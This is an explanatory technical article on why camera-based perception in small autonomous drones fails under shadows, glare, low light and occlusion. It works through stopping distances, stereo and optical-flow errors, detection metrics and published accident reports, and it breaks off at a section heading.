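# Reliability of AI-based perception in autonomous drones: how shadows, lighting and occlusion cause misclassified obstacles and lost targets

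## How a small drone perceives obstacles and targets

A small autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself for at least part of a flight. It usually has four rotors and weighs a few kilograms at most. Companies and public services use such drones to inspect power lines, film sport, map land and search for missing people. All of these jobs require the drone to avoid trees, walls and wires. Some also require it to follow a target, which is one chosen person, vehicle or animal. Most small drones do both using cameras and software trained on large numbers of example images.

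Cameras depend on light, so a change in lighting can change what the software detects. DroneDeploy's *Understanding Obstacle Avoidance*, a help page for the company's drone-mapping software, lists sunlight, reflections and cloud shadows among the possible causes of false obstacle warnings. A drone can also lose its target behind a tree or a parked van, and may then follow someone else.

### The perception chain

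*Vision-Based Learning for Drones* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2023) divides a camera-guided drone into three parts: sensors that record the surroundings, image processing that extracts information from the recordings, and a flight controller that turns it into commands. The perception chain divides the same process into finer steps. The drone uses the camera image to estimate distances and detect objects, builds a map or a track from the results, and passes it to the planner, which decides where to fly.

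A drone's camera converts light into a grid of brightness and colour values many times a second. The US drone maker Skydio (2026) states in its *Dock for X10 Operator Manual* that the X10 maps its surroundings with six navigation cameras. For night flights, the company sells infrared lamps that flash 12.5 times a second in step with the camera frames. At that rate, a drone moving at 10 m/s would travel 0.8 m between images.

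Distance estimation turns these images into a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance in metres instead of a colour. The software either compares the views of two cameras mounted side by side (stereo) or uses a neural network that has learned to infer depth from a scene's appearance. Some pixels may have no value, which means the distance is unknown, and the later steps need a rule for these gaps. *Omni-IGN* (2026), a drone navigation project, reports that its learned stereo method covered a laboratory and an office more completely than conventional depth cameras, whose measurements often contain invalid regions.

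The detector is a network that finds and labels objects in a single image. It outputs a list in which each entry usually contains a category such as "person", a rectangle around the object (the bounding box) and a confidence score. Xiao and colleagues distinguish detectors that first propose candidate regions and then classify them from detectors that do everything in one pass. One-pass detectors, which include the widely used YOLO family, are generally slightly less accurate but better suited to real-time work, which matters because a drone's onboard computer has little capacity to spare.

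A drone can steer around a tree without a detector to label it, as long as the depth image shows something solid in the right place. Many systems collect distances from depth images in an occupancy map, a grid of the surrounding space in which each cell holds the estimated probability that it is blocked. The map also requires an estimate of the drone's position and motion, which drones often get from visual-inertial odometry, a method that combines camera images with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. If the motion estimate is wrong, the system records a correct distance in the wrong cell.

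To follow a target, a drone needs a tracker, which is software that follows one chosen object from image to image. The tracker takes the object's last known position and appearance, along with the new image, and returns a new bounding box.

The planner receives the map, the target's position if there is one, and the goal of the flight. It returns a path or a speed command. *Collision Prevention*, a page in the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, describes a simple safety function of this kind. The function divides the plane around the drone into 72 sectors of 5 degrees and stores the latest distance measurement and its time for each sector. When the pilot commands a movement, the function checks every sector on that side and limits the speed so that the drone can stop at a set minimum distance. By default it allows no movement towards a sector without data. The operator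 of Skydio's X10 can choose the clearance. The standard setting is about 66 cm. The manual marks the closer settings of about 28 cm and 10 cm as riskier, and at the closest one a distance error of 10 cm uses up the whole margin.

Not every drone uses all of these steps. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) contrasts the classical sequence of estimating depth, building a map and planning a path with systems that plan directly on the latest depth image and with networks that turn images straight into steering commands. Leaving out the map saves time but removes the record of earlier measurements that could correct a single bad image.

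### Other sensors and the case for cameras

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and it works in the dark. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and smoke better than light but give a coarser picture. Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a sound and are useful only at short range. Thermal cameras record heat, so they can show a person in complete darkness. *Aerial Autonomy Under Adversity* (Randieri, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) reviews all four and finds none that suits every condition.

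Small drones mostly use cameras, largely because of weight, power and price. Xiao and colleagues describe lidar as too bulky and power-hungry for an agile drone's payload, and cameras as cheap and light by comparison. Lidar is still common on larger models. *Time-Optimized Safe Navigation in Unstructured Environments through Learning Based Depth Completion* (2025) lists cameras and lidar as the two main sources of depth on board a quadrotor.

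Radar may become a lighter alternative. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) mounted an automotive-grade radar on a quadrotor and processed its data on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The drone dodged approaching balls in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres. But a ball in open air is a much easier case than a branch among other branches, and the researchers note that radar has poor resolution and high noise in cluttered places.

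### False obstacles, missed obstacles and lost targets

A false obstacle is one that the drone reports where none exists. According to DroneDeploy, the drone slows down, stops or flies around any obstacle it detects, whether or not the obstacle is real. This may only interrupt a survey, but a sudden swerve can carry the drone towards a real obstacle, and repeated false alarms tempt the operator to switch off obstacle avoidance. DroneDeploy says that disabling avoidance may be an option in some edge cases, but that it increases the risk and should be done only over an area that is certainly clear.

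A missed obstacle is a real obstacle that the drone fails to report in time to avoid it, which usually results in a collision. A wall reported correctly but too late counts as missed, because the drone will still hit it. Manufacturers exclude some objects from obstacle avoidance. Skydio, for example, tells operators that the X10 does not avoid moving vehicles, thin wires or thin branches.

Track loss means that the tracker no longer follows the chosen object, whether or not it reports the loss. If it reports the loss, the drone can hover, search the area where the target disappeared or hand control back to a person. If it switches to another object without reporting it, it keeps producing a plausible bounding box and nothing prompts a search. A filming drone then follows a stranger, and a rescue crew may watch the wrong walker while the missing person moves out of range.

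### Stopping distance

How early the drone must report an obstacle depends on its speed, its delay and its brakes. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay between the moment the obstacle comes into range and the start of braking, and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is

D = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the drone covers before it reacts, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 5 m/s², the drone covers 3 m before it begins to brake and another 10 m before it stops, 13 m in all.

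Suppose the same drone correctly detects a wall, but only at 8 m. Only 5 m remain after the delay, so the drone hits the wall at about 7 m/s. To stop within 8 m, it would have had to fly no faster than about 7.5 m/s.

The delay of 0.3 s is realistic. PX4's documentation says that an external vision system may lag by as much as 0.2 s, and that the aircraft typically takes another 0.1 to 0.5 s to follow a new speed command. At the upper end of both figures, the stopping distance in the example grows to 17 m. Speed has an even larger effect because it is squared in the second term. The *Phantom 4 Series Disclaimer and Safety Guidelines*, for an older DJI camera drone, warn that above 14 m/s the aircraft cannot brake automatically at a safe distance from an obstacle. With the example's braking and 0.3 s delay, a drone at that speed would need almost 24 m to stop.

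Swerving can take less room than stopping. Mandaokar and Rinner derive a critical distance for it:

d = R + v·(t + √(2y/a))

Here *R* is the clearance the drone must keep, measured from centre to centre, *y* is the sideways distance it has to move, *a* is now the sideways acceleration, and *v* is the closing speed. The square root is the time the sideways movement takes. In a head-on approach, *y* equals *R*. With their clearance of 0.8 m and the speed, delay and acceleration from the braking example, the critical distance is about 9.5 m. A drone that detects the wall at 8 m is therefore not guaranteed to get around it either, though a collision is not certain.

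The same researchers compared the effects of faster sensors and longer range. With a sensing range of 2 m and a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², cutting the delay from 26 to 7 milliseconds raised the permissible speed only from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s. Extending the range from 2 to 8 m, with the delay fixed at 15 milliseconds, quadrupled it from 3.44 to 13.78 m/s. These delays are far shorter than those in PX4's documentation, so an ordinary drone still gains from reacting faster. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) also links a drone's maximum speed to its sensing range and to sensor and processing delays. Anything that shortens the distance at which a camera system recognises an obstacle, such as dusk or glare, lowers the drone's safe speed.

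### Precision, recall and overlap

Testers measure a detector by comparing its bounding boxes with boxes people have drawn around the real objects. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects the detector found.

Suppose a set of test images shows 10 people, and the detector draws 8 boxes labelled "person", 6 of which match a real person. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Raising the minimum confidence score for a box usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the detector then discards doubtful boxes, some of which are correct.

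A detector's box counts as a match if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and testers often require at least 0.5. Suppose one of the two failed boxes in the example surrounds a woman and her shadow. Her true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, while the detector's box is 100 by 100. The boxes share 4,000 of the 10,000 pixels they cover, so the overlap is 0.4. The tester therefore records both a false detection and a missed person, even though the detector did respond to her.

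The three figures describe single images and do not measure time. A detector may reach high recall on a test set and still recognize each wall only when it is 8 m away. Randieri and colleagues therefore list latency and robustness, as well as precision and recall, as measures for safety-critical drones.

### Shadow, lighting and occlusion

The shadow of a tree or building stays almost still on the ground and often has a sharp edge that resembles the boundary of a solid surface. Shadows lengthen as the sun sinks. When the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.8 m tall casts a shadow about 5 m long on level ground, which from above can cover more of the image than the person does. Cloud shadows have soft edges, drift with the wind and can darken the whole view within seconds. The drone's own shadow moves with it and is most visible at low height and during landing. Because the sun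 is a disc rather than a point, the shadow of an aircraft 30 cm across loses its dark core beyond roughly 30 m from the aircraft.

Darkness, glare and sudden changes in light can all impair a drone's perception. Randieri and colleagues describe how images taken in the dark lose contrast and gain noise, and detectors miss objects. Skydio (2026) warns in its *X10 Operator Manual* that low light can impair obstacle avoidance on flights without the company's lamps. Glare comes from the sun or from reflective surfaces such as water. According to the manual for an earlier model, the Skydio 2, a low sun can temporarily blind the cameras and make the drone's flight cautious or jerky. Even without direct glare, a scene may exceed the camera's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts that it can record in one image. Obstacles in deep shade then disappear into black, and those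 against the sun disappear into white. Light changes suddenly when a drone leaves a tunnel or flies out from under trees, and the camera needs a moment to adjust its exposure.

Occlusion occurs when something nearer to the camera hides part or all of an object. Under partial occlusion, the software has to work from the part of the target that is still visible, such as the head and shoulders of a man behind a car. Under full occlusion, it has no view of the target. If a drone hovers far away and opposite a hedge 10 m long, a cyclist riding behind the hedge at 5 m/s is out of sight for two seconds, or 25 consecutive images at 12.5 images a second.

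A camera also cannot measure distances behind a wall, so the map cells there remain unknown until the drone has moved far enough to see around the corner. If the planner treats unknown space as blocked, the drone may stop where the way is clear. If it treats unknown space as free, the drone may come upon an unseen obstacle at close range. PX4 leaves this choice to the operator. One setting allows flight towards sectors without data, which is otherwise blocked. The documentation warns that, with this setting on, a drone whose sensor fails could fly freely into the area that sensor had covered.

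## What light and shadow do to the camera image and to motion estimates

Many perception errors begin in the camera, before any software interprets the image. An image that is too dark, too bright or blurred holds less information about the scene, which leaves less for every later processing step to use.

### Exposure, noise and saturation

During the exposure time, each pixel of a camera sensor converts light into electrons, and the camera turns the number of electrons into a brightness value. Navigation cameras on small drones usually have a fixed lens opening, so they can brighten an image only with a longer exposure time or higher gain, which amplifies the signal after the pixel has collected it. Photographers measure changes in light in stops, each a doubling or halving.

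Gain adds no information, because it amplifies the noise (the random variation in pixel values) along with the signal. Part of the noise comes from the light itself, which arrives in separate particles at random moments. A pixel that collects *N* electrons on average varies by about √N from one image to the next. The electronics add a further error, the read noise *r*. The signal-to-noise ratio is

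SNR = N / √(N + r²)

Suppose each pixel in a sensor can hold up to 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 5 electrons. These figures are illustrative, as are the inputs to the other worked examples in this section. A pixel with 5,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 70. With 10 electrons, the ratio is 1.7, which makes the edge between two dark surfaces hard to tell from noise.

The limit at the bright end is saturation, when a pixel is full and records the maximum value no matter how much more light falls on it. A white van and the sunlit concrete behind it may both come out pure white, with no edge between them, and darkening the image afterwards does not restore the edge. The example sensor has a dynamic range of 10,000 divided by 5, or 2,000, which is about 11 stops.

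Lens flare occurs when light from the sun or a lamp bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens. It produces bright spots or rings and spreads a haze over the image. Suppose a tree trunk has a brightness of 50 units against a background of 100. A haze that adds 100 units raises them to 150 and 200, so the background is a third brighter than the trunk instead of twice as bright.

### Flying into a hangar

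Lux is the unit for the amount of light falling on a surface. When a drone flies from sunlight of 50,000 lux into a hangar at 100 lux, the light drops by a factor of 500, or about nine stops.

At the doorway, one image may contain both the indoor and outdoor scenes. Surfaces also differ in how much light they reflect. A white wall may reflect 80% and a black tyre 4%, a factor of 20. The brightest object outside can therefore be 10,000 times as bright as the darkest one inside. This range is more than 13 stops, but the sensor can capture only 11, so some part of the scene will appear black or white at any exposure.

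Automatic exposure measures the brightness of one image and corrects the settings for a later one, so the first image after a sudden change in light is wrongly exposed. Many controllers also limit the correction per image so that a passing reflection doesn't make the picture flicker. If the exposure can at most double from one image to the next, the camera needs nine images to correct for a nine-stop drop in light. At 30 images a second that takes 0.3 s, during which a drone at 10 m/s flies 3 m.

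A pixel that collected 5,000 electrons outdoors collects 10 in the first image indoors, and the count then doubles with each image. After four doublings it reaches 160, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12, and large edges may be usable although the image is still dark. But each patch of wall looks twice as bright as in the previous image, which can mislead software that recognises patches by their brightness.

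Exposure is harder to correct when the drone flies back outdoors. The first image is mostly white, and saturated pixels don't indicate how much too bright the scene is, so the controller has to cut the exposure step by step until detail returns.

The camera's direction also matters. A forward camera faces the dark doorway before the drone gets there, so its exposure can start to adapt as the opening fills more of the picture, whereas a downward camera records sunlit ground until the drone crosses the threshold.

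### Motion blur

An exposure of 0.2 ms might suit the sunlit ground outside. The camera would need 100 ms to collect the same light in the hangar, which is three times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. It could instead expose for 10 ms and make up the remaining factor of 10 with gain.

The longer exposure smears the image whenever the camera moves. For a rotating camera, the length of the smear near the centre of the image is

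b = f·ω·t

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *ω* the rate of rotation in radians per second and *t* the exposure time. With a focal length of 400 pixels, a turn of 1 rad/s (about 57 degrees a second) and an exposure of 10 ms, the smear is 4 pixels long. At the outdoor exposure of 0.2 ms, the same turn smears the image by less than a tenth of a pixel. In the hangar, a cable one pixel wide that lies across the direction of the smear keeps only a quarter of its contrast. Sideways flight adds blur of its own, equal to f·v·t divided by the distance of the object. Passing a wall 5 m away at 5 m/s adds another 4 pixels.

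A shorter exposure reduces blur but collects less light. The table shows this tradeoff for a dark surface from which a pixel collects 100 electrons in 10 ms.

| Exposure time | Blur at 1 rad/s | Electrons collected | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 4 pixels | 100 | 8.9 |
| 5 ms | 2 pixels | 50 | 5.8 |
| 2.5 ms | 1 pixel | 25 | 3.5 |
| 1.25 ms | 0.5 pixels | 12.5 | 2.0 |

The better setting depends on the object. A van covers so many pixels that much of the noise averages out, whereas a thin cable needs a sharp image. The drone can also slow its turn to 0.25 rad/s, which would limit blur to one pixel while keeping the 10 ms exposure and the ratio of 8.9.

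### How a drone measures its motion from images

Optical flow is the apparent motion of visual features between two consecutive images. *BatMobility* (2023), a paper on flying drones without cameras, describes flow sensors as the most common and cheapest way to stabilise a small drone where there is no GPS. These sensors usually contain a small camera pointed at the ground. When the drone moves right, the view slides left, and the flight controller uses this shift to hover in place or to check that the drone is moving as commanded.

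A shift in pixels is not yet a speed. For a level drone with a downward camera, the conversion is

v = h·(s/f − ω)

Here *h* is the height, *s* is the shift in pixels per second, and *ω* is the part of the drone's rotation, measured by a gyroscope, that moves the picture in the same direction. The calculated speed is proportional to the height, so it doubles if the distance sensor reads 2 m when the true height is 1 m.

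Flow sensors can also measure speed only up to a limit. PX4FLOW, which combines a camera, a gyroscope and an ultrasonic distance sensor, could follow shifts of up to 4 pixels between images of 64 by 64 pixels, according to *Efficient and Accurate Downfacing Visual Inertial Odometry* (2025). At 250 images a second and a height of 1 m, that corresponded to 1.5 m/s. The limit rises in proportion to height, so it would be 4.5 m/s at 3 m. The image rate also leaves at most 4 ms for each exposure, which restricts how far such a sensor can adapt to dusk.

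Visual-inertial odometry estimates the drone's movement in all directions and its rotation. The software picks out small patches with strong contrast, such as corners, finds them again in the next image and calculates which camera movement would explain the shifts. Some patches lie on moving objects, so the software has to leave them out. PickNik's *How Ingenuity Knows Where It Is And Where It's Going* (2021) explains that the algorithm on Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, finds the largest set of patches that move consistently and estimates the motion from that set.

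When the camera images are unusable, the drone can still estimate its motion from accelerometers and gyroscopes. These work in the dark, but their errors build up. A constant acceleration error *e* causes a position error of ½·e·t² after a time *t*. With an error of 0.1 m/s², the position estimate is off by less than 1 cm after the 0.3 s at the hangar door, but by 5 m after ten seconds without usable images.

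### Bland ground and water

Flow sensors fail in the dark and over surfaces without trackable features, such as smooth concrete. *BatMobility* attributes the same weaknesses to more expensive camera methods, including visual odometry. Ingenuity was also flying over a sandy plain without landmarks before the crash that ended its last flight.

In *Optical Flow with Parrot Minidrones*, a guide to programming toy-sized drones, MathWorks warns that optical flow values fall to zero over a uniform surface or in low light, and that the drone then drifts and may crash. Zero is also the correct reading for a drone that hovers perfectly still, so if a gust pushes the drone across a polished floor at 1 m/s, the flight controller gets no sign of an error and makes no correction. MathWorks added crash-prediction flags to its hovering project for this reason.

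Wrong values other than zero can cause more violent motion. ArduPilot's *Optical Flow Sensor Testing and Setup*, part of the documentation for another open-source autopilot, calls for at least 15 m of clear space on the first flight that relies on the sensor instead of GPS, because bad velocity estimates can make the aircraft lean to its maximum angle very quickly and with little warning. Before that flight, the operator flies gently at heights between 0.5 and 3 m and checks in the log that the sensor's rotation readings agree with the autopilot's gyroscope.

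Water often has plenty of texture, but ripples drift with the wind and current, and glints flash on and off. If the largest consistent set of features lies on the surface of a river flowing at 1 m/s, the software measures motion relative to the river, and a drone holding its position by those features drifts downstream at 1 m/s.

### Moving shadows

Shadow edges have the kind of contrast that feature-tracking software selects. In *Real-World Evaluation of Optical Flow with Varying Lighting Conditions*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ge (2025) tested how much false motion this causes. Ge fixed a phone camera to a tripod, changed only the light, and ran four optical-flow neural networks on pairs of images. Nothing in the scenes moved, so the correct motion estimate was always zero.

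Moving shadows indoors caused false motion estimates of 4 to 29 pixels on average, depending on the network. Switching or dimming the lamps caused errors of 4 to 23 pixels, which suggests that changes in brightness alone can disturb the matching. Glare from a torch at the edge of the view caused errors below 0.4 pixels in three of the networks and 3 pixels in the fourth. Outdoors, under the shifting shadows of leaves, the errors were between 1.5 and 4 pixels.

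The indoor figures probably overstate the everyday problem, because Ge picked the image pairs that showed each effect most clearly. They also don't show how the error is distributed across the image. Under moving indoor shadows, between 14% and 43% of the pixels were off by more than 3 pixels, so on average most of each image still appeared nearly motionless. Software that looks for the largest consistent set of features could often ignore the pixels with large errors, but a sensor that averages motion over the whole image could not.

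### The drone's own shadow

The sun's rays are nearly parallel, so a drone's shadow always lies directly opposite the sun as seen from the drone. If a downward-facing camera stays level and keeps its heading, the shadow stays in the same place in the image wherever the drone flies, and only shrinks as the drone climbs. Motion estimates based on the shadow's edges therefore show no movement, even though the ground around the shadow is moving through the image.

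The drone's own shadow appears in the image from a downward-facing camera only when the sun is high enough for the lens's field of view. If the camera covers 30 degrees either side of straight down, the sun must be more than 60 degrees above the horizon. A wide-angle lens that covers 60 degrees either side lowers that threshold to 30 degrees.

If a drone moves at 2 m/s and its own shadow, which moves with it, supplies 40% of the tracked features, a sensor that averages all features reports 1.2 m/s. Software that follows the largest consistent set of features still reports 2 m/s, but its estimate drops to zero once the shadow supplies the majority.

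Experiments on other robots fit this reasoning. Seegmiller and Wettergreen (2011), in *Optical Flow Odometry with Robustness to Self-shadowing*, tested a single downward camera on two mobile robots at up to 2 m/s. When the robot's shadow dominated the image, discarding features with inconsistent motion was not enough to make the speed estimate accurate. It became accurate when the software also avoided picking features on or near shadow edges. By contrast, NASA's *Ingenuity's Shadow During Third Flight* shows the Mars helicopter's shadow in navigation camera images from April 2021, and NASA could align those images using only the position the helicopter had calculated on board. A shadow that covers a small part of a well-textured scene apparently need not disturb the motion estimate.

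Street lamps can make the error worse. Their rays spread out from a point, so the drone's shadow moves over the ground faster than the drone does. With a lamp 8 m high and a drone at 4 m, the shadow moves twice as fast. If the drone drifts away from the lamp at 0.5 m/s, its shadow moves in the same direction at 1 m/s. A sensor that tracks the shadow then measures the drone as moving backwards at 0.5 m/s, and the flight controller pushes it further forwards.

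This would explain an anecdote in the blog post *Drone* (2013), whose writer flew a Parrot AR Drone on a dark street at 1:30 in the morning. The drone drifted badly, and the writer guessed that it was trying to hover above its own shadow, cast on the road by a street light. A reader suggested testing this by lighting up the shadow with a torch to see whether the drift changed, but the guess remains untested.

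Software must find the drone's shadow before it can mask it. *Drone Shadow Tracking* (2019), a paper on removing drone shadows from aerial films, explains that this is hard because the shadow is small and full of holes, changes shape as the drone turns or crosses uneven objects, and disappears over dark ground. Navigation software has an advantage because it can calculate the sun's direction from the time, position and heading, and ignore the part of the image where the shadow should fall.

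### Published light limits and two accidents

DJI warns in its manual for the M300, an industrial drone, that light intensity and surface texture easily affect the accuracy of the vision system. The system may not work properly over water, over transparent or highly reflective surfaces, or over surfaces of a single colour or without clear texture. A separate infrared distance sensor works only on large, diffuse obstacles that reflect more than 10% of the light. The warnings include no other figures, so an operator at dusk has no lux limit to compare with a light meter reading.

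*Vision Systems*, a report from CHIRP, a confidential safety reporting programme for UK aviation, describes an accident on 7 October 2024. An M300 drone was surveying the Thames in London from a height of about 1 m. When the pilot paused the mission to avoid a pier, the drone unexpectedly lost height and fell into the water. The report lists the cause as undetermined.

CHIRP believes the downward sensors caused the accident. It understands that some versions of the M300 switch them on automatically below 5 m. It thinks the infrared sensor and the air-pressure altimeter then gave conflicting heights, because water reflects little infrared light and waves distort the reflection. This is plausible, but the report describes no test of it, and it concerns a distance sensor rather than the camera. The accident is therefore weak evidence about optical flow over water.

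The programme's advisory board thought it would have been wise to switch off the downward vision system so close to the water. In CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13* (2025), the board also called the manual a little confusing because it specifies reflective obstacles but warns against highly reflective ones. The board suggested that DJI add an upper limit for reflectivity.

Darkness contributed more clearly to the accident in CHIRP's *Obstacle Collision*, though it did not start it. A newly qualified pilot practising a rapid descent at night brought a DJI M30T down from about 80 m to 3 m, pushed the wrong control stick forward and flew into a fence. It was too dark for the obstacle sensors, which might otherwise have stopped the drone. With the 0.3 s delay and 5 m/s² braking used earlier, a drone 3 m from a fence can stop only if it is flying at about 4 m/s or less, so working sensors might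 not have prevented the collision. The operator afterwards recommended keeping night flights simple and providing lighting for take-off and landing.

### Steering by the target in changing light

A drone that follows a target can measure its position relative to the target instead of the ground. *NOVA* (Saviolo and Loianno, 2025) describes a system, built at New York University, that does this without needing texture on the ground. It uses a 1.3 kg quadrotor with a stereo camera and inertial sensors. A detector searches a crop of the image around the target's last position. The software combines stereo distances with depth from a neural network and takes the most common distance inside the bounding box as the distance to the target. A filter then merges the result with the inertial readings 200 times a second.

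The drone followed a mannequin on an off-road vehicle from a sunlit gravel lot through a metal hangar and out again. The camera image went from overexposed to almost completely underexposed, and GPS failed inside the hangar. The researchers placed two similar mannequins near an exit as decoys. In the flight they describe in detail, the detector found the target 96.2% of the time, and the drone did not switch to a decoy. Across four flights, two in each direction, the drone's closest approach to the target ranged from 8.6 to 8.9 m, outside the 8.0 m limit.

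The results show that a drone can keep following through a change in light of this kind. Saviolo and Loianno flew no other system on the route, so the results do not show whether ordinary odometry would have failed there. They also give no light levels in lux, so the hangar cannot be compared with the nine-stop example. The detection rate does not show whether the misses were scattered or consecutive at the doorway, where consecutive misses would matter most.

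The method requires the target to be visible at the start and to belong to a category the detector can recognise. Beyond 30 to 40 m, stereo distance estimates become unreliable, and the drone may accelerate sharply towards the target. If the target is out of sight for long, the drone also loses its position reference.

### Exposure control, wider dynamic range and lamps

Exposure control adds no weight to the drone. The software can cap the exposure time according to how fast the drone is rotating. A cap of 5 ms limits blur to 2 pixels at 1 rad/s with a 400-pixel focal length. The planner can also slow the drone before a doorway, so that it travels less far while the exposure adapts. Adaptation takes nine images, during which the drone covers 0.9 m at 3 m/s, compared with 3 m at 10 m/s.

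High-dynamic-range cameras combine a long and a short exposure. If the long exposure lasts 16 times as long as the short one, the example sensor's dynamic range grows by four stops to 15, enough to cover the 13 stops at the hangar door. But if the camera takes the exposures one after the other, the drone moves between them. When the drone rotates at 1 rad/s, a 5 ms gap shifts the image by 2 pixels, which the software has to correct. The technique also helps little when the whole scene is dark.

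Lamps help there over a short range. The light reaching an object falls with the square of its distance from the lamp, so a lamp that gives 100 lux at 2 m gives only 4 lux at 10 m. A drone that relies on lamps may therefore detect obstacles later and has to fly more slowly. Short flashes synchronized with the camera, like those of Skydio's infrared lamps, can also reduce blur, because a 1 ms flash freezes the scene much as a 1 ms exposure would. But the bright patch on the ground moves with the drone, so its edge can make the drone appear stationary, just as the drone's shadow does.

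A second flow sensor is another option. PX4's *Optical Flow* describes planned support for two sensors in version 1.17 of the autopilot, as a backup or to combine different operating ranges. Two identical cameras would probably both fail over dark water, so the benefit depends on choosing sensors with different weaknesses.

### Thermal and event cameras

The sun can disable thermal cameras even though they do not need visible light. *AE-UAV* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows a drone flight against the sun in which the thermal camera blanked out its image to protect the sensor. The colour camera's images blurred severely during fast manoeuvres.

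An event camera avoids both problems in their examples. It has no common exposure time. Each pixel independently reports an event, with a time accurate to microseconds, whenever the brightness at that point changes by a certain amount. A moving shadow edge therefore triggers events just as a solid object does, and when the drone moves, the whole textured background triggers them too. In Jiang and colleagues' recordings, only 0.38% of the events came from the target.

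The researchers mounted an event camera on one drone and filmed another from 15 to 100 m away. They recorded 178 sequences, about 78% of them at night, and tested six detectors and six trackers. The table gives results for the best detector and tracker overall and for YOLOX-S, a general-purpose detector. The detection score combines precision and recall at several overlap thresholds. The tracking score is roughly the average overlap between the tracker's box and the true one. The two scales differ, so only the changes along each row are comparable.

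| Method | Day | Night, target's lights on | Night, target's lights off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMamba (detector) | 53.4% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
| YOLOX-S (detector) | 48.0% | 25.1% | 31.4% |
| FocusTrack (tracker) | 59.9% | 59.3% | 61.9% |

In darkness, the best detector's score fell by more than a third, while the best tracker was almost unaffected. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the area searched. A detector has to find the target in the whole image, where noise at night creates false candidates. A tracker is given the target's true position at the start and then searches only near the target's last position. The detectors did slightly better with the target's lights off, probably because flickering lamps in the background resemble a drone's navigation lights.

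This suggests that a drone following a person or vehicle can keep its target after dark more easily than it can find the target again once it has gone behind a tree. For collision avoidance, the direction of approach matters more than the time of day. When the two drones flew towards each other, every detector scored below 24% and FocusTrack fell to 47%, although only 19 of the sequences were head-on, so there was little training data for this case.

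Event cameras also let software choose how often to assemble events into an image, but the trackers performed poorly when that rate changed. FocusTrack, trained at 30 images a second, scored 60% at that rate and 41% at 200, where each image contains far fewer events. All the tests used one type of target drone. The colour and thermal images served only as illustrations, so the scores do not compare event cameras with ordinary cameras on the same flight.

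## How distance estimates create false obstacles and miss real ones

A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance, which the software must estimate from a stereo pair or a single image. An error in either method can put a false obstacle in the drone's path or miss a real one.

### Stereo matching

A stereo camera takes two images at the same time through lenses a fixed distance apart, called the baseline. Nearby objects shift more between the images than distant ones. This shift, measured in pixels, is called the disparity.

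The software first corrects the lens distortion and aligns the images so that each point in the scene falls in the same row of both. It then takes a small patch around a pixel in the left image, slides it along the same row of the right image, and calculates how much the images differ at each position. The position with the smallest difference gives the disparity. Many programs add a penalty for jumps in disparity between neighbouring pixels, because most surfaces are continuous, and then refine the result to a fraction of a pixel.

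Finally, the software searches again from right to left and discards pixels for which the two searches disagree. This left-right check leaves gaps in the depth image. For the remaining pixels, the distance is

Z = f·B/d

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the baseline and *d* the disparity. A small disparity error δd causes a distance error of about

δZ ≈ Z²·δd/(f·B)

The distance error grows with the square of the distance. The table shows the error caused by a half-pixel disparity error for an example camera with a focal length of 400 pixels and a baseline of 0.10 m. The last column gives the exact distances calculated when the disparity is half a pixel too high or too low.

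| True distance | Disparity | Approximate error | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 8 pixels | 0.31 m | 4.7 to 5.3 m |
| 10 m | 4 pixels | 1.25 m | 8.9 to 11.4 m |
| 20 m | 2 pixels | 5 m | 16 to 26.7 m |

Random errors of this size partly average out over several images, and they shrink as the drone approaches the obstacle. A misaligned camera causes an error that averaging cannot reduce, because it is the same in every image. If a hard landing turns one of the two cameras by 0.1 degrees, every disparity changes by 0.7 pixels, and a wall at 10 m appears at about 12 m or 8.5 m, depending on which way the camera turned.

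### Wrong matches

Larger errors occur when the software matches a patch to the wrong part of the other image. A railing with evenly spaced bars has several equally good matches. If the software picks a neighbouring bar a distance *s* away, it reports the railing's distance as Z·B/(B + s) or, if *s* is smaller than the baseline, possibly as Z·B/(B − s). With the example camera and bars 5 cm apart, a railing at 5 m may appear at 3.3 m or at 10 m. The drone would brake too early in the first case and too late in the second. The left-right check may not catch the error, because both searches can pick the same wrong bar.

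On a blank wall, every patch looks like its neighbours, so the match a program picks depends on noise. Some programs reject such pixels, which leaves a hole where the wall should be. Others fill the hole from the surrounding pixels, which works if the wall has a visible frame or corner at the same distance and fails if the nearest texture belongs to something far behind it. Deep shadow causes the same problem on a textured surface, because the noise in a dark image can hide the texture.

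Glare often affects one lens more than the other. A uniform haze has little effect on programs that compare the pattern within a patch instead of its absolute brightness, but a bright flare spot covers the pattern. If a flare spot appears in both images, its position in each depends on that lens's optics, so the shift between the two spots is unrelated to any real distance. A shift of 10 pixels would produce a false obstacle at 4 m.

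Reflections can produce a perfect stereo match at the wrong distance. A drone 4 m from a glass façade may pick up the reflection of a tree that stands 10 m in front of the glass. To both cameras, the reflected tree appears 10 m behind the glass, so the measured stereo distance is 14 m and the drone may fail to detect the glass.

An ordinary shadow should not have this effect. Both cameras see its edge at the same place on the ground, so a correct match gives the distance to the ground. The edge can improve stereo matching by adding contrast to a plain surface. A shadow interferes with stereo matching mainly when it is so dark that the texture inside it disappears, or when the light changes too fast for the cameras to adjust their exposure.

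### The edges of objects

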